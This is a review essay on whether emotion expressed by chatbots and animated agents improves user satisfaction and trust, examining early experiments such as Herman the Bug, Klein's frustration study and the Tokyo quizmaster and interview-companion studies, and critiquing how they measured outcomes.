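# Does Expressed Emotion in Dialogue Systems Improve User Satisfaction? From Early Empathic Agents to Large Language Models

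## Emotion in conversational systems, and how satisfaction and trust are measured

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in writing or speech, such as a customer-service chatbot or a voice assistant. Many dialogue systems express emotion, meaning that their words, voice, face or gestures make them appear to feel something, whether or not they feel anything. Researchers have studied how people react to such displays since the 1990s. Papers on emotional chatbots often cite experiments from around 2005 with animated, scripted characters as evidence that users are more satisfied with systems that express emotion.

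Whether those experiments support the claim depends largely on what the researchers measured. User satisfaction is the user's own judgement that an interaction or service was good. Trust is a willingness to rely on the system. A person may also like a system, feel less stressed while using it, or keep using it for months, and none of these guarantees the others. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments in which people dealt either with a computer agent or with a human who performed equally well. On average, people found the agents less likeable and less competent than the humans, but were about as satisfied with the interaction and relied on the agents about as much.

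### Scripted characters and language models

Experiments in the early 2000s typically used embodied agents, conversational programs that appear on screen with a face or body. Prendinger and Ishizuka, in *Introducing the Cast for Social Computing*, describe such characters as presenters, sales staff and tutors, with synthetic emotions and personalities meant to make them believable conversation partners. To create the emotion, developers wrote the lines in advance, artists drew the gestures, and a recording or speech synthesiser supplied the voice. Rules then selected from this material while the program ran. For example, if the user gave a wrong answer, the character would show a sad face and speak a line of regret.

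One well-documented example is Herman the Bug, a churlish cartoon insect that Lester, Converse and colleagues built into a children's program about plants (*The Persona Effect*, 1997). Herman consisted of 30 animated segments, 160 audio clips and several songs, and software chose which to play next based on what the pupil was doing.

Unlike a scripted character, a large language model composes each reply piece by piece in response to the conversation so far, using a neural network that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Developers can push the model towards a warm manner, meaning one that is friendly, caring and suggests good intentions, through further training or written instructions, but they do not control the exact words. A researcher can build two versions of a scripted character that differ only in one emotional line, whereas two versions of a language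 model may differ in length, content and accuracy as well as tone. Time is another difference. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) contrasts the early experiments, typically single sessions with a fixed-rule computer, with current chatbots that adapt to the individual user.

### The idea that people respond socially to computers

Much of the early work rests on a thesis that Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass developed at Stanford in the 1990s. They argued that people automatically apply the social rules they use with each other to computers and other media, even when they believe it makes no sense to do so. *The Media Equation* summarizes this as "media equal real life". Their evolutionary explanation was that, for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain has no separate way of dealing with a machine that does. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass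 and Moon, 2000) calls the process mindless, meaning that people follow the social script without thinking about whether it fits. If the thesis is right, an apology from a cartoon should work somewhat like an apology from a person.

The best-known test concerned politeness. People tend to rate a teacher more kindly when the teacher asks them than when a third party does. In the experiment, each participant took a short lesson and then a test on a desktop computer, which displayed messages praising its own teaching. Participants then rated the lesson, either on that computer or on an identical one in the next room. Those who stayed at the first computer gave higher ratings.

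The experiment can support conclusions about cause because it has a control condition and random assignment. The group that moved next door was the control, and its members had the same experience except for the one thing under study. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, which should spread individual differences, such as a fondness for computers or a tendency to give high ratings, about evenly between them. Without random assignment, a gap between the groups could simply reflect who was in them.

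A gap can still arise by luck. Researchers judge this with a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two conditions had the same effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real difference. The p-value is not the probability that the finding is wrong, and it does not measure how large or important the difference is. To compute the p-value, researchers divide the gap by the uncertainty around it to get a number called t, then account for the degrees of freedom, which are roughly the number of independent observations minus the number of averages calculated from them.

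In the politeness comparison, 20 people gave average scores of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. The published result was t(17) = 3.5, which chance alone would produce in well under 1% of experiments. (The 17 is the degrees of freedom. Twenty people in two groups would give 18, so presumably one person's data were missing.) Nearly thirty years later, Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA is short for the thesis that "computers are social actors"), followed the original script with 132 participants. Both groups averaged 5.7 (t(130) = −0.2, p = 0.852).

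Sample size is part of the reason to take the second result seriously. If a real effect moves scores by half a standard deviation (half the typical spread of scores from person to person), an experiment with ten people in each group has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting it. Heyselaar calculated that 128 people would give a four-in-five chance. When a small experiment does reach significance at the 0.05 level, it is often because chance exaggerated the difference between groups.

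The number of independent people is what matters in a sample, but published statistics are not always based on that number. The politeness study also compared how widely the answers varied on each questionnaire item, treating the 21 items as cases. The test's 20 degrees of freedom could be mistaken for a sample of about twenty participants, but they come from the number of adjectives on the questionnaire. Similarly, a thousand sensor readings from ten people are evidence about only ten people.

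Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to new technology and do so less as it becomes familiar. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants in 2022 assumed the two computers shared data and so were polite on both. The scores fit this second explanation rather well, since both groups scored at the level of the original polite group. Either way, the automatic, universal response that Reeves and Nass described has not held up in its simple form. Leichtmann and Nitsch also failed to find it in 2020, when they adapted the politeness experiment in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) for robots.

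People also respond differently depending on what they believe about their partner. Schechtman et al. had participants converse in text with a computer that gave scripted replies, and told some of them that a person in the next room was typing. Those participants did far more to establish a relationship. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 people. A language model's replies created more closeness than human replies did, but only when the replies were labelled as human.

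Another reason for caution about applying the thesis to emotional chatbots is that the politeness experiment did not test the effect of expressed emotion. Its computer had no face or voice, used no words that suggested feelings, and referred to itself as "this computer". The thesis still gives a reason to expect that expressed emotion will affect people.

### The persona effect

The study of Herman the Bug came closer, because Herman had a character. Lester and colleagues gave 100 pupils, aged 12 on average, about an hour with one of five versions. All five looked and sounded the same, but their advice ranged from spoken explanations with animations to a muted version with no problem-solving advice. The pupils rated the program and the bug, mostly on five-point scales, and all five versions scored well. Lester and colleagues called this the persona effect, meaning that the mere presence of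 a lifelike character, even an unexpressive one, can strongly improve how learners judge their experience. They suspected that it was partly caused by innate human responses to social stimuli, which is close to the thesis of Reeves and Nass.

But the experiment had no group of pupils who used the plant program without a bug, a comparison Lester and colleagues proposed as a follow-up. Without it, the high ratings might have come from the game itself or from an hour away from ordinary lessons. The study also did not isolate expressed emotion, since every version of the bug showed joy and congratulated pupils for a correct choice. Pupils rated the usefulness of the muted version's advice 4.5 out of 5, the same as the most expressive version's, even though those who used the muted version did worse on the knowledge test than those who used the more effective versions.

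Later researchers did compare interfaces with and without a character. Yee, Bailenson and Rickertsen (2007), in *A meta-analysis of the impact of the inclusion and realism ...*, combined 25 such studies and found that adding a face explained about 2.5 per cent of the variation in results. The effect was larger on questionnaires and interviews than on task performance and memory. For text chatbots, *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses ...* (2025) covers 142 papers with 41,642 participants and reports an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations. This means that about 64 per cent of people who met the more human-like chatbot would score above the average of those who met the plainer one. The effect is modest, and it covers human-like features in general, of which emotion is only one.

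### Kinds of emotion and empathy

Experiments on "emotional" systems differ in whose situation the emotion is about. A program helping a student whose computer has lost an essay might express self-oriented emotion about its own success ("I'm delighted, I found the fault at the first try!") or empathic emotion about the student's loss ("I'm so sorry your essay is gone").

Paiva, Leite and colleagues (2017) note in *Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots* that empathy has no generally agreed definition. They sort existing definitions into those that stress understanding another's emotional state, those that stress responding to it with feeling, and those that require both. A machine shows cognitive empathy when it appears to the user to understand what they feel ("You worked on it all week, so this must seem like a week wasted"). It shows affective empathy when it appears to share the feeling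 ("It makes me sad as well to think of all that work gone").

The first of these two lines expresses no emotion of the program's own. When a study finds that users prefer an "empathetic" chatbot, the reason may therefore be that they like being understood, rather than that they like a machine that seems to feel.

### What each kind of measure can show

Questionnaires are the most direct way to measure satisfaction, because satisfaction is the user's own judgement. But participants often guess what a study is about, and many give the answer the experimenter seems to want. Psychologists call the cues that prompt this demand characteristics, and a cartoon that apologises with a drooping face is quite a strong one. Lester and colleagues tried to limit the problem by keeping answers anonymous, leaving pupils alone with the form, and telling them that honest opinions would improve the software.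 If the politeness thesis holds even sometimes, ratings can also be inflated when users rate an agent on its own screen, like the participants who stayed at the first computer. Reeves and Nass concluded more generally that a survey alone cannot detect people's social responses, because people are not aware of them.

Body signals avoid some of this bias, because people cannot easily adjust them to please anyone. The most common one in this research is skin conductance, which Prendinger and Ishizuka recorded in their experiments. It rises with arousal, and researchers often interpret a rise as stress. But excitement and effort also raise arousal, and a user with a low reading may be calm or bored. Skin conductance therefore doesn't show whether the user thought the service was good.

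Behavioural measures are more concrete. They include how long people stay, whether they come back, and whether they act on what the system recommends. Following advice is the closest of these to a measure of trust, and people have little reason to do it out of courtesy when the outcome matters to them. Time spent is much harder to interpret, since a long conversation may mean that the user enjoyed it or could not get an answer. Return visits are evidence of continued use, but weaker evidence when the experimenter pays for each session. Studies often don't measure the results that people ultimately care about. In a meta-analysis of health chatbots, Qin et al. (2025) warn that too few studies examined health outcomes for firm conclusions about them.

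Some researchers instead ask outside judges to read the conversations and rate qualities such as empathy in the replies. Judges can compare many systems without knowing which is which, and they have no relationship with the program that might bias their scores. But because they are not the users, their scores describe the text and cannot establish that the user felt better.

Finally, some studies have people choose between two versions of a system, or between continuing and stopping. In *Towards Caring Machines*, Bickmore and Picard let users of an exercise adviser pick a sentimental farewell or a plain one. A choice shows which option someone prefers, but not how strongly or why, and someone who picks the better of two poor systems may not be satisfied with either.

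Every measure of trust describes the user and leaves open whether the system is trustworthy, meaning that it deserves reliance, for example because its answers are correct. Bickmore and Picard make a similar distinction when they separate authentic trust and caring from interface behaviours that only produce the perception of them. A friendlier manner can raise trust without making the system's answers more accurate. To tell whether added trust is a benefit, a researcher has to know when the system was right, and ideally include cases where it was wrong.

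An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose researchers build Pip, an animated character that helps people book train tickets. When a train is full, one version of Pip says "I'm so sorry, that must be frustrating", while the other only reports that the train is full. The researchers randomly assign 50 people to each version. In both versions, Pip once recommends a ticket that it says is the cheapest but clearly isn't.

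| Measure (invented figures) | Pip with sympathy | Pip without sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction rating, 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Average rise in skin conductance during booking | 12% | 12% |
| People who used Pip again within a month | 14 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| People who bought the wrongly recommended ticket | 31 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

A paper could cite the first row to claim that expressed emotion increased satisfaction, and this would be correct for the ratings. The second row gives no sign that sympathy made booking less stressful, and the third gives no sign that it brought people back. Another paper could correctly cite the last row as evidence that sympathy builds trust. But Pip's recommendation was equally bad in both versions, so the extra trust led eleven more people to lose money.

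## A text program that sympathised with frustrated players (1999)

One of the earliest tests of sympathetic words from a computer used only text. In *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, Klein, Moon and Picard (1999) had 70 people play a dull computer game, answer questions on the screen, and then play again for as long as they liked. People who received sympathy between the two games played the second one for longer. Jonathan Klein built the program for his master's thesis at the MIT Media Lab under Rosalind Picard. One of the thesis readers was Clifford Nass, who had argued with Reeves that people treat computers socially.

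The experiment directly measured how long participants played. Participants also rated how frustrated and how satisfied they felt, and the sympathetic program made no detectable difference to those ratings. Later work still often cites the experiment as evidence that an empathetic computer relieves frustration.

### How Klein frustrated the players

Asking people to feel frustrated doesn't work, so Klein needed a cover story. Posters around MIT offered $10 for trying out a new web game and $100 to each of the two best scorers. Players had five minutes to steer a figure through a maze and collect treasure. The instructions stressed that intelligence mattered more than reflexes, which Klein expected to motivate people at MIT.

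The game froze nine times for 36 of the 70 players, mostly towards the end. The freezes lasted about 80 seconds in total, and the clock kept running. The browser window displayed the usual message about contacting a server, but the game was stored on the computer they were using, and Klein had programmed every delay.

The delays made players somewhat more frustrated. Those who had delays rated their frustration after the first game at 4.8 on average, compared with 3.6 for those who had none (p = 0.037).

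### What the program wrote

Each player then answered one of three questionnaires. All three took roughly the same time and used the same chatty phrases ("Okay", "Hmm") so that none would seem friendlier than the others. The ignoring version had questions about details such as the size of the figure and the visibility of the treasure. The venting version had questions about how bad the delays were and how frustrated, tense or angry the player felt, and it ended with an empty text box. The program did not respond to anything the player entered.

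The support version also asked how frustrated the player was, from 0 to 10, but it used the answer. *Computer Response to User Frustration* (Klein, 1999) describes the script, which began with active listening, or putting the player's apparent feelings into words. A player who entered 8 read, "Wow! It sounds like you felt terribly frustrated playing this game." The program then asked, "Is that about right?", with buttons for yes and no.

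Clicking "no" brought up an apology for the misunderstanding and a list of corrections, such as a little less or a lot more frustrated. The program could try this three times, apologising more heavily each time, and on the last attempt it let the player describe the feeling freely. Clicking "yes" brought up a statement of empathy, "That must feel lousy", with a remark about having a simple game "derailed by something out of your control". The script ended with "This computer apologizes to you for its part" in the bad experience.

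Players who reported little frustration got milder lines. Someone who entered 2 read that "things could have gone better" and that it was good the game had not been terribly frustrating. For most players, the sympathetic part was four sentences over two screens.

"That must feel lousy" is cognitive empathy, and the apology comes closest to empathic emotion, though it is a restrained example. Every player in the support group received all of these responses, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the apology from that of the paraphrase, or from that of the program simply reacting to what people told it. Klein and colleagues themselves asked whether both empathy and sympathy were necessary.

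### How long people kept playing

In the second game nobody had delays and there was no prize. Players had to continue for three minutes and could then stop whenever they wanted, up to a limit of 20 minutes. Klein had made the game tedious on purpose, so that people would have little reason to stay. The thesis gives these averages:

| Questionnaire | Minutes played, no delays in first game | Minutes played, delays in first game |
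|---|---|---|
| Ignored feelings | 8.1 | 11.6 |
| Let players vent | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| Gave support | 11.7 | 16.1 |

Klein and colleagues tested these differences with an analysis of variance, which compares several groups at once. Its statistic, F, is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them, so a value well above 1 is hard to attribute to chance. They published F(2,64) = 8.00, p < 0.01, for the type of questionnaire and F(1,64) = 9.20 for the delays. The statistical tables in the thesis give 9.20 for the questionnaire and 8.00 for the delays, so the two values seem to have been swapped in the published text. Both effects are significant either way.

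Across delayed and undelayed players, people who got support played for 14.0 minutes, against 9.9 for those whose feelings the program ignored (t(45) = 2.63) and 8.3 for those who vented (t(44) = 3.97). The published p-value for the comparison with ignoring is below 0.01, but the thesis table has 0.012. People who vented played slightly less than those who were ignored, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Klein suspected that venting makes people relive the annoyance without helping them get past it.

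The effect of support is large, and if anything the averages understate it, because the program stopped five of the twelve delayed players in the support group at 20 minutes. But Klein did not assign people to the versions entirely at random. Sessions tended to run two versions at a time, the venting versions ran first, and the choice sometimes depended on which version was free of bugs that day. People who signed up early may have differed from those who came later, so the comparison with venting is less secure than its p-value suggests.

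### Did the sympathy relieve frustration?

Klein and colleagues reasoned that frustrated people want to get away from what frustrated them, so longer play should indicate relief. The players who experienced delays were more frustrated and, by this reasoning, should have stopped sooner, but they played about three minutes longer than the others.

Klein and colleagues attribute this to a rebound, in which a smooth second game pleasantly surprised people whose first game had kept freezing. They therefore compare questionnaires only among players with the same first game. This is a sound way to show that the support script lengthened play. But the rebound also means that people can play longer for reasons other than being calmer, so play time is a poor gauge of frustration.

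If the script worked by soothing the annoyance of the delays, it should also have helped delayed players more. Compared with the ignoring version, support added about four and a half minutes for players who had delays and a little over three and a half for those who had none. This difference between the effects, called an interaction, was not close to significant (F(2,64) = 0.62, p = 0.54).

Klein answers that almost everyone was somewhat frustrated after the first game, because of the prize money, the slow figure and some real bugs, so both groups had frustration to relieve. This is reasonable, and with 11 or 12 people in each cell the experiment could have missed a modest interaction. But the results would look much the same if the script worked on anyone, frustrated or not. Players may have enjoyed the attention, or kept playing out of courtesy towards a computer that had been polite to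 them. The script also told the more frustrated players that the problem was outside their control, which could restore their confidence without any sympathy.

As a further test of the relief account, Klein predicted in the thesis that calmer players would concentrate better and collect more points per minute. Players in the support group scored more in total, but only because they played longer.

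Klein went through a number of rival explanations:

- **Time on the questionnaire.** The average time between the games was 4.2 minutes for ignoring, 5.4 for venting and 4.9 for support, which does not match the order of the play times.
- **Influence from the experimenter.** Players were alone in the room from the instructions for the first game until the end of the second.
- **Who the players were.** Gender, gaming experience and a questionnaire on how easily people become emotional did not account for the result.
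- **The chance to complain.** The venting version offered that too, and it did not lengthen play.
- **Irritation.** Some people play games to calm down, so a script that annoyed them might have kept them at it. Klein replied that no player reported feeling worse because of the questionnaire, and that frustration ratings after it did not correlate with play time.

The reply about irritation relies on the players' own ratings, which Klein otherwise considered too unreliable to count against the relief account. Two of the twelve delayed players in the support group rated themselves as more frustrated after the questionnaire than before it, and both played until the program stopped them. Two people are very little evidence, but they show that players can be annoyed and still play for a long time.

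### What the players reported

After the second game, the players filled in a paper form about how they had felt at several points in the session. Klein had expected higher satisfaction and lower frustration in the support group. Neither appeared:

| What players rated | p-value for the type of questionnaire |
|---|---|
| Frustration after the questionnaire | 0.58 |
| Whether the questionnaire made them feel better or worse | 0.72 |
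| Satisfaction after the second game | 0.47 |

These results do not rule out an effect of sympathy on feelings. Players were recalling earlier moments, and with about 23 players per questionnaire the experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Klein also had reasons to trust behaviour over ratings, since people are poor judges of their own emotions and dislike admitting to weak ones. But behaviour also has to be interpreted. Klein asked players why they had stayed as long as they did, and the categories for sorting the answers included wanting to beat a score, being hungry, and believing that the researchers expected the full 20 minutes. Any of these can change the length of a session without changing the player's satisfaction.

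The experiment therefore supports the claim that a few sympathetic sentences made people continue with a boring task, which may matter to a company, but not the claim that users were more satisfied. Klein's thesis conflates continued use with satisfaction when it credits the script with "much higher demonstrated satisfaction rates", although the satisfaction ratings had shown no difference.

Other accounts interpreted play time as relief from frustration. In the abstract of the longer paper, published in *Interacting with Computers* in 2002, Klein, Moon and Picard concluded that a computer can "undo some of the negative feelings it causes". Picard (2005) listed the finding in lecture slides as a "behavioral effect of reduced frustration". In the abstract of *Practical Approaches to Comforting Users with Relational Agents* (2007), Bickmore and Schulman presented it as known that expressed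 empathy helps to alleviate frustration and makes users like an agent more.

### Later attempts with characters on screen

Researchers soon tried the idea with embodied agents. Prendinger and Ishizuka's group in Tokyo built a quizmaster that apologised for delays, while others stayed closer to Klein's design. The best-known follow-up, Hone's *Empathic agents to reduce user frustration* (2006), reports three small studies with 42 participants in all. Hone measured frustration directly, which is a better test of relief than measuring play time.

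*User Frustration*, a student review by Doshi from the University of Auckland, describes the procedure. People played a web game that Hone had deliberately made frustrating, clicked a button when they had had enough, and rated their frustration. In one study, an agent that responded to the rating with sympathy lowered later ratings more than a version that only confirmed the rating. In another, the same words worked better when they came from a picture of a woman with a speech bubble than as text alone. A female character also did better than a male one, though the two differed in clothes and appearance as well as gender.

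Hone concluded that the findings confirmed Klein's. The results are in the same direction as Klein's, but groups of about seven people provide weak evidence. Participants also gave their ratings to the program that had just sympathised with them, so politeness and demand characteristics could both have lowered the scores.

Two other groups found that sympathy could make matters worse. In *The impact of frustration-mitigating messages delivered by an interface agent*, Baylor, Warren and colleagues (2005) had students fill in a web survey that an error message kept blocking. An animated character called Survey Sam then apologised, expressed empathy or stayed silent. Of the 57 students who responded to the invitation, 30 completed the survey. Those who got either message reported significantly more frustration than those who got none, and they blamed the program instead of themselves. Baylor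 and colleagues suggest that the messages confirmed to students that they had a right to be frustrated.

Klein's figures show a slight trend in the same direction. Among delayed players, those who received support remembered more frustration from the first game (5.6) than those whose feelings the program ignored (3.8), though the differences between questionnaires were not significant.

Baylor and Rosenberg-Kima's *Interface agents to alleviate online frustration* (2006) then compared a visible Sam with a voice alone and found the visible character more effective, especially with the empathetic message. The abstract emphasises the shift in blame but omits the rise in frustration. Whether that shift is a benefit depends on the aim, since a student who stops blaming themselves for a software fault has learned something true but may be angrier with the software.

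Jaksic, Branco and colleagues (2006), in *The effectiveness of social agents in reducing user frustration*, tested a talking character on a shopping website, some versions of which had many broken links. The character reacted to shoppers' facial expressions, which the researchers watched remotely, according to Doshi. Moderately frustrated shoppers said it helped somewhat, while highly frustrated ones said it often made things worse.

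The results may conflict partly because Klein's players got their apology and then a game that worked, whereas the shoppers met the character while they were still struggling with the site. People may accept an apology more easily once the fault is gone. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model's competence lowered users' rated frustration about three times as much as its warmth did.

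## Two Tokyo experiments: an apologetic quizmaster and a job-interview companion

Klein had to infer relief from how long people kept playing. Helmut Prendinger, Mitsuru Ishizuka and their colleagues in Tokyo tried to observe it more directly, by attaching sensors to people's fingers while they interacted with an embodied agent. In the first experiment, an arithmetic quiz, skin conductance fell more when the agent apologised for a delay. In the second, a mock job interview, a comforting agent made no overall difference, and the team found a benefit only after narrowing the analysis to one part of the conversation. They reported no satisfaction ratings from either experiment.

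### The quiz

Mori, Prendinger and colleagues (2003) describe the quiz in *Using Bio-signals to Track the Effects of a Character-based Interface*. Twenty male students, all native speakers of Japanese, did mental arithmetic under time pressure. An animated character called Shima presented five numbers one after another. The student had to add them and then subtract one of the first four, so he had to remember the individual numbers as well as the total.

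Every student received 1,000 yen, and the one with the best record of correct and fast answers got 5,000 more. In six of the thirty questions, Shima paused for 6 to 14 seconds before the fifth number. Like the freezes in Klein's game, these delays threatened something the player wanted. The students knew that the program was a prototype that might contain bugs.

The team randomly assigned ten students to each of two versions. In the emotional version, Shima smiled and sounded happy for students when they answered correctly, and looked sad, with drooping shoulders, when they answered wrongly. If there had been a delay, Shima then made a gesture that Japanese people recognise as an apology and said, "I apologize that there was a delay in posing the question." In the plain version, Shima replied only "right" or "wrong" and never mentioned the delays. The character blinked and moved slightly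 in both versions. Since nobody played without a character, we cannot tell from this experiment whether the apology would have worked without one.

### What the sensors recorded

The team had hoped to identify specific emotions using a model by the psychologist Peter Lang, which places every emotion on two scales: arousal, from calm to excited, and valence, from unpleasant to pleasant. They planned to measure arousal through skin conductance and valence with a sensor for blood flow and heart rate. But the blood-flow sensor is very sensitive to movement and gave reliable data for only six of the twenty students, so the team could use only the arousal data.

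Mori and colleagues excluded two students, both from the plain version, because their skin conductance values were extreme. In all eighteen who remained, skin conductance rose significantly during the delays.

They then compared each student's average during the delays with the average shortly afterwards, when Shima either apologised for the delays or ignored them. Skin conductance fell by 0.14 on average in students who received an apology and rose by 0.08 in those who did not (t(16) = −2.47, p = 0.025). The 16 degrees of freedom match eighteen students in two groups, so this test counted each student once.

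By these figures, the gap between the versions is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. But with groups of ten and eight, a gap has to reach about one standard deviation to be significant, so any significant result would have looked large. The two exclusions are another weakness, because they removed a fifth of the students who got no apology, and Mori and colleagues do not give the result with those students included.

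The team also expected Shima's smiles and sad looks to lower skin conductance when students heard whether their answer was right, but the difference was not significant (t(16) = 1.75, p = 0.099). They expected the emotional version to have no effect on scores, and students averaged 28.5 correct answers out of 30 with it and 28.4 without it. Mori and colleagues cite van Mulken and colleagues (1998), who found that an on-screen character did not affect what people understood or remembered. They add that their sums may have been too easy for the character to make a difference.

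The high scores also mean that the experiment barely tested sympathy for wrong answers. A student with 28.5 correct answers has made one or two mistakes, so Shima rarely had a reason to look sad. In the emotional version, the character did little except show pleasure with the student and apologise six times.

Shima reacted to the answer before apologising, so a student in the emotional version had usually just seen the character smile. The smile could explain part of the fall in skin conductance. The smiles had no significant effect, which counts against this, but a sample of eighteen could easily have missed a moderate one.

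### What the students reported

After the quiz, the students rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 10. Mori and colleagues give these averages:

| Statement | Plain version | Emotional version |
|---|---|---|
| The quiz was difficult | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| The delays were frustrating | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| The quiz was enjoyable | 6.6 | 7.2 |

All three differences favour the emotional version, but none is significant. Perceived difficulty came closest to significance (t(17) = 1.74, p = 0.1). Mori and colleagues call this a tendency when they report the ratings, but their conclusions list a positive effect on perceived difficulty as one of three main results.

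Enjoyment is the item on the list closest to satisfaction. But a 0.6-point gap between two groups of ten is weak evidence, and whether students enjoyed a game is somewhat different from whether they thought the program had served them well.

The frustration ratings raise the same problem as Klein's, since the apology had no clear effect on them. Mori and colleagues argue that the students underestimated their own frustration, because their ratings were middling even though every student's skin conductance had risen during the delays. They therefore prefer body signals to self-reports.

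The argument assumes that skin conductance rose because students were frustrated. But each delay came when a student was holding four numbers and a running total in mind, with money at stake. The effort of remembering them, or suspense about the fifth number, would also raise arousal. If that caused the rise, the ratings may have been accurate. One would also expect an average of about 5 out of 10 from people who found six short delays mildly annoying.

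### The journal version

Prendinger, Mori and Ishizuka published the study again in 2005, as *Using Human Physiology to Evaluate Subtle Expressivity ...* in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*. In the abstract, they report using questionnaires as well as physiological data, and they give results for stress and perceived difficulty. They do not mention measuring satisfaction there, although later papers on emotional chatbots cite the article to support claims about satisfaction.

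The claim about stress had meanwhile become firmer. In 2003 the team wrote that an empathic character "may significantly decrease user frustration and stress". In their 2005 abstract, they wrote that an empathic response "can significantly decrease user stress", and dropped frustration, which the students had rated much the same in both versions.

### Regret or information?

The apology expressed regret and acknowledged that the program had caused the delay, while the plain version did neither. A student competing on speed would want to know whether the program had detected the fault, and might reasonably hope that an acknowledged delay would not count against them. The acknowledgment could therefore be calming whether or not the character seemed sorry.

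A third version, in which Shima said in a neutral voice that the question had been delayed, could have separated the two. If skin conductance had fallen as much after that sentence as after the apology, the useful part would have been the information. Without such a version, the result supports only the conclusion that students calmed down more after a character admitted and apologised for a fault than after it ignored the fault, which is narrower than the conclusion the team drew.

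The apology also expressed little empathy. Shima did not mention the student's feelings, whereas Klein's program had described its users' feelings and asked whether the description was right.

### From a sensor reading to a sympathetic remark

Shima's apologies were scripted, and the program did not use the sensor readings during the quiz. The team next built a character that responded to such readings in real time. *Persona Effect Revisited* (2003) describes an early version, which mirrored the user's emotional state in a simulated job interview. The character then became the Empathic Companion, which comforted the interviewee.

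Prendinger, Mori and Ishizuka (2005) describe the finished system in *Recognizing, Modeling, and Responding to Users' Affective States*. One animated character plays the interviewer and asks awkward questions, such as whether the applicant would work unpaid overtime. A second character, the companion, is there to comfort the applicant. The program tells users that the interviewer cannot see the companion.

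In each of the ten rounds, the interviewer asks a question, the user clicks on one of several prepared answers, the interviewer comments on the answer, and the companion speaks to the user. If the user admits to having no work experience, the interviewer may say, "Then you are not the kind of person we are looking for". At the end, the interviewer offers or refuses the job, depending on how well the user answered.

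The companion's remark depends on how the user's skin conductance and forearm muscle activity compare with their normal levels. The program records those levels before the interview, while the user listens to relaxing music for a minute. During the interview, it averages each signal over five seconds, which the team took to be the typical length of an emotion. Skin conductance 15 to 30 per cent above normal counts as "high", and anything beyond that as "very high". Muscle activity counts as "high" when it is more than three times the normal level.

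These categories go into a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities, such as the probability that a person is aroused given high skin conductance. Following Lang's model, the network classifies high arousal with negative valence as "frustrated", high arousal with positive valence as "joyful", and low arousal with positive valence as "relaxed".

Muscle activity was meant to indicate valence, but in this application it often changed too little to be useful, so the team added the user's chosen answer to the network. An answer that does not satisfy the interviewer makes a negative emotion more probable. The companion therefore often infers from a bad answer that the user feels bad.

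The last step is to choose a reply. The program assigns a utility, a number for how desirable the outcome is, to each combination of emotion and reply, and picks the reply with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of a reply = sum over emotions of (probability of the emotion × utility of that reply for that emotion)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network estimates a 0.7 probability that the user is frustrated and a 0.3 probability that the user is joyful. If an empathic reply has a utility of 1 for a frustrated user and 0 for a joyful one, its expected utility is 0.7. If congratulations have a utility of 1 for a joyful user and 0 for a frustrated one, their expected utility is 0.3, so the companion shows empathy. The team set the utilities so that users in a negative, aroused state would receive empathy, because they assumed that such states hinder people in stressful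 situations.

There are four types of reply:

| Reply | When the companion gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Show empathy | User seems aroused and negative | "Maybe you felt a bit bad to be asked this kind of question" |
| Encourage | User seems calm | "You appear calm and don't have to worry" |
| Congratulate | User seems aroused and positive | "Well done!" |
| Ignore | Always, in the unsupportive version | "Let us go on to the next question" |

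The example of empathy in the table is cognitive empathy, while other lines began "I am sorry" and so expressed regret as well.

Prendinger, Mori and Ishizuka say that they set the probabilities in line with the literature but that the concrete numbers are "made up". They also say they did not design the study to test a model of emotion recognition. This matters more for the companion than for Shima, whose apologies for delays could not be wrong because the program had caused the delays. The companion made claims about what a person was feeling, and nobody checked whether they were true.

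### What the interview experiment found

The evaluation had ten participants, staff and students of the University of Tokyo aged 23 to 40. The team randomly assigned five to the supportive companion and five to the unsupportive one, which always used the "ignore" reply. The team recorded skin conductance and heart rate but left out the muscle sensors for simplicity. The companion's estimates of valence must therefore have been based only on the user's answers.

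Participants received no questionnaire, although the researchers note that one would have been possible, so the experiment cannot show whether people liked the companion, found its remarks helpful or would have used the system to prepare for a real interview.

The team predicted that people with the supportive companion would be less aroused and feel less negative, averaged over the whole interview, but found no significant difference between the two versions.

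Prendinger, Mori and Ishizuka suggest several reasons. Users spent most of the time dealing with the interviewer, and the companion spoke only at the end of each round. The comforting remarks may not have been comforting. Heart rate may not indicate negative feelings in everyone, and an average over the whole interview may be too coarse to show short reactions. These are all plausible, but a simpler possibility is that the companion had no effect. With five people per version, the experiment could not have distinguished no effect from a moderate benefit.

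They then analyzed only the periods when the interviewer was asking a question. They reasoned that people feel stress when they expect a question they cannot answer well, and that the companion might relieve it. During these periods, skin conductance was much lower with the supportive companion (t = −5.49, p = 0.0002). It settled at the normal level as the interview went on, but kept rising in the group with the unsupportive companion. Average heart rate, however, was higher with the supportive companion. The team says heart rate rises with negative emotions, so the two measures give conflicting evidence about whether the companion helped.

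The team ran this analysis after the planned one had failed. Each round had four parts and there were two signals, so there were eight such comparisons to choose from. If they were independent and the companion had no effect, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 0.05 level is about one in three. Choosing among eight comparisons could not easily produce a p-value as small as 0.0002, but the team may have calculated the test in a way that could.

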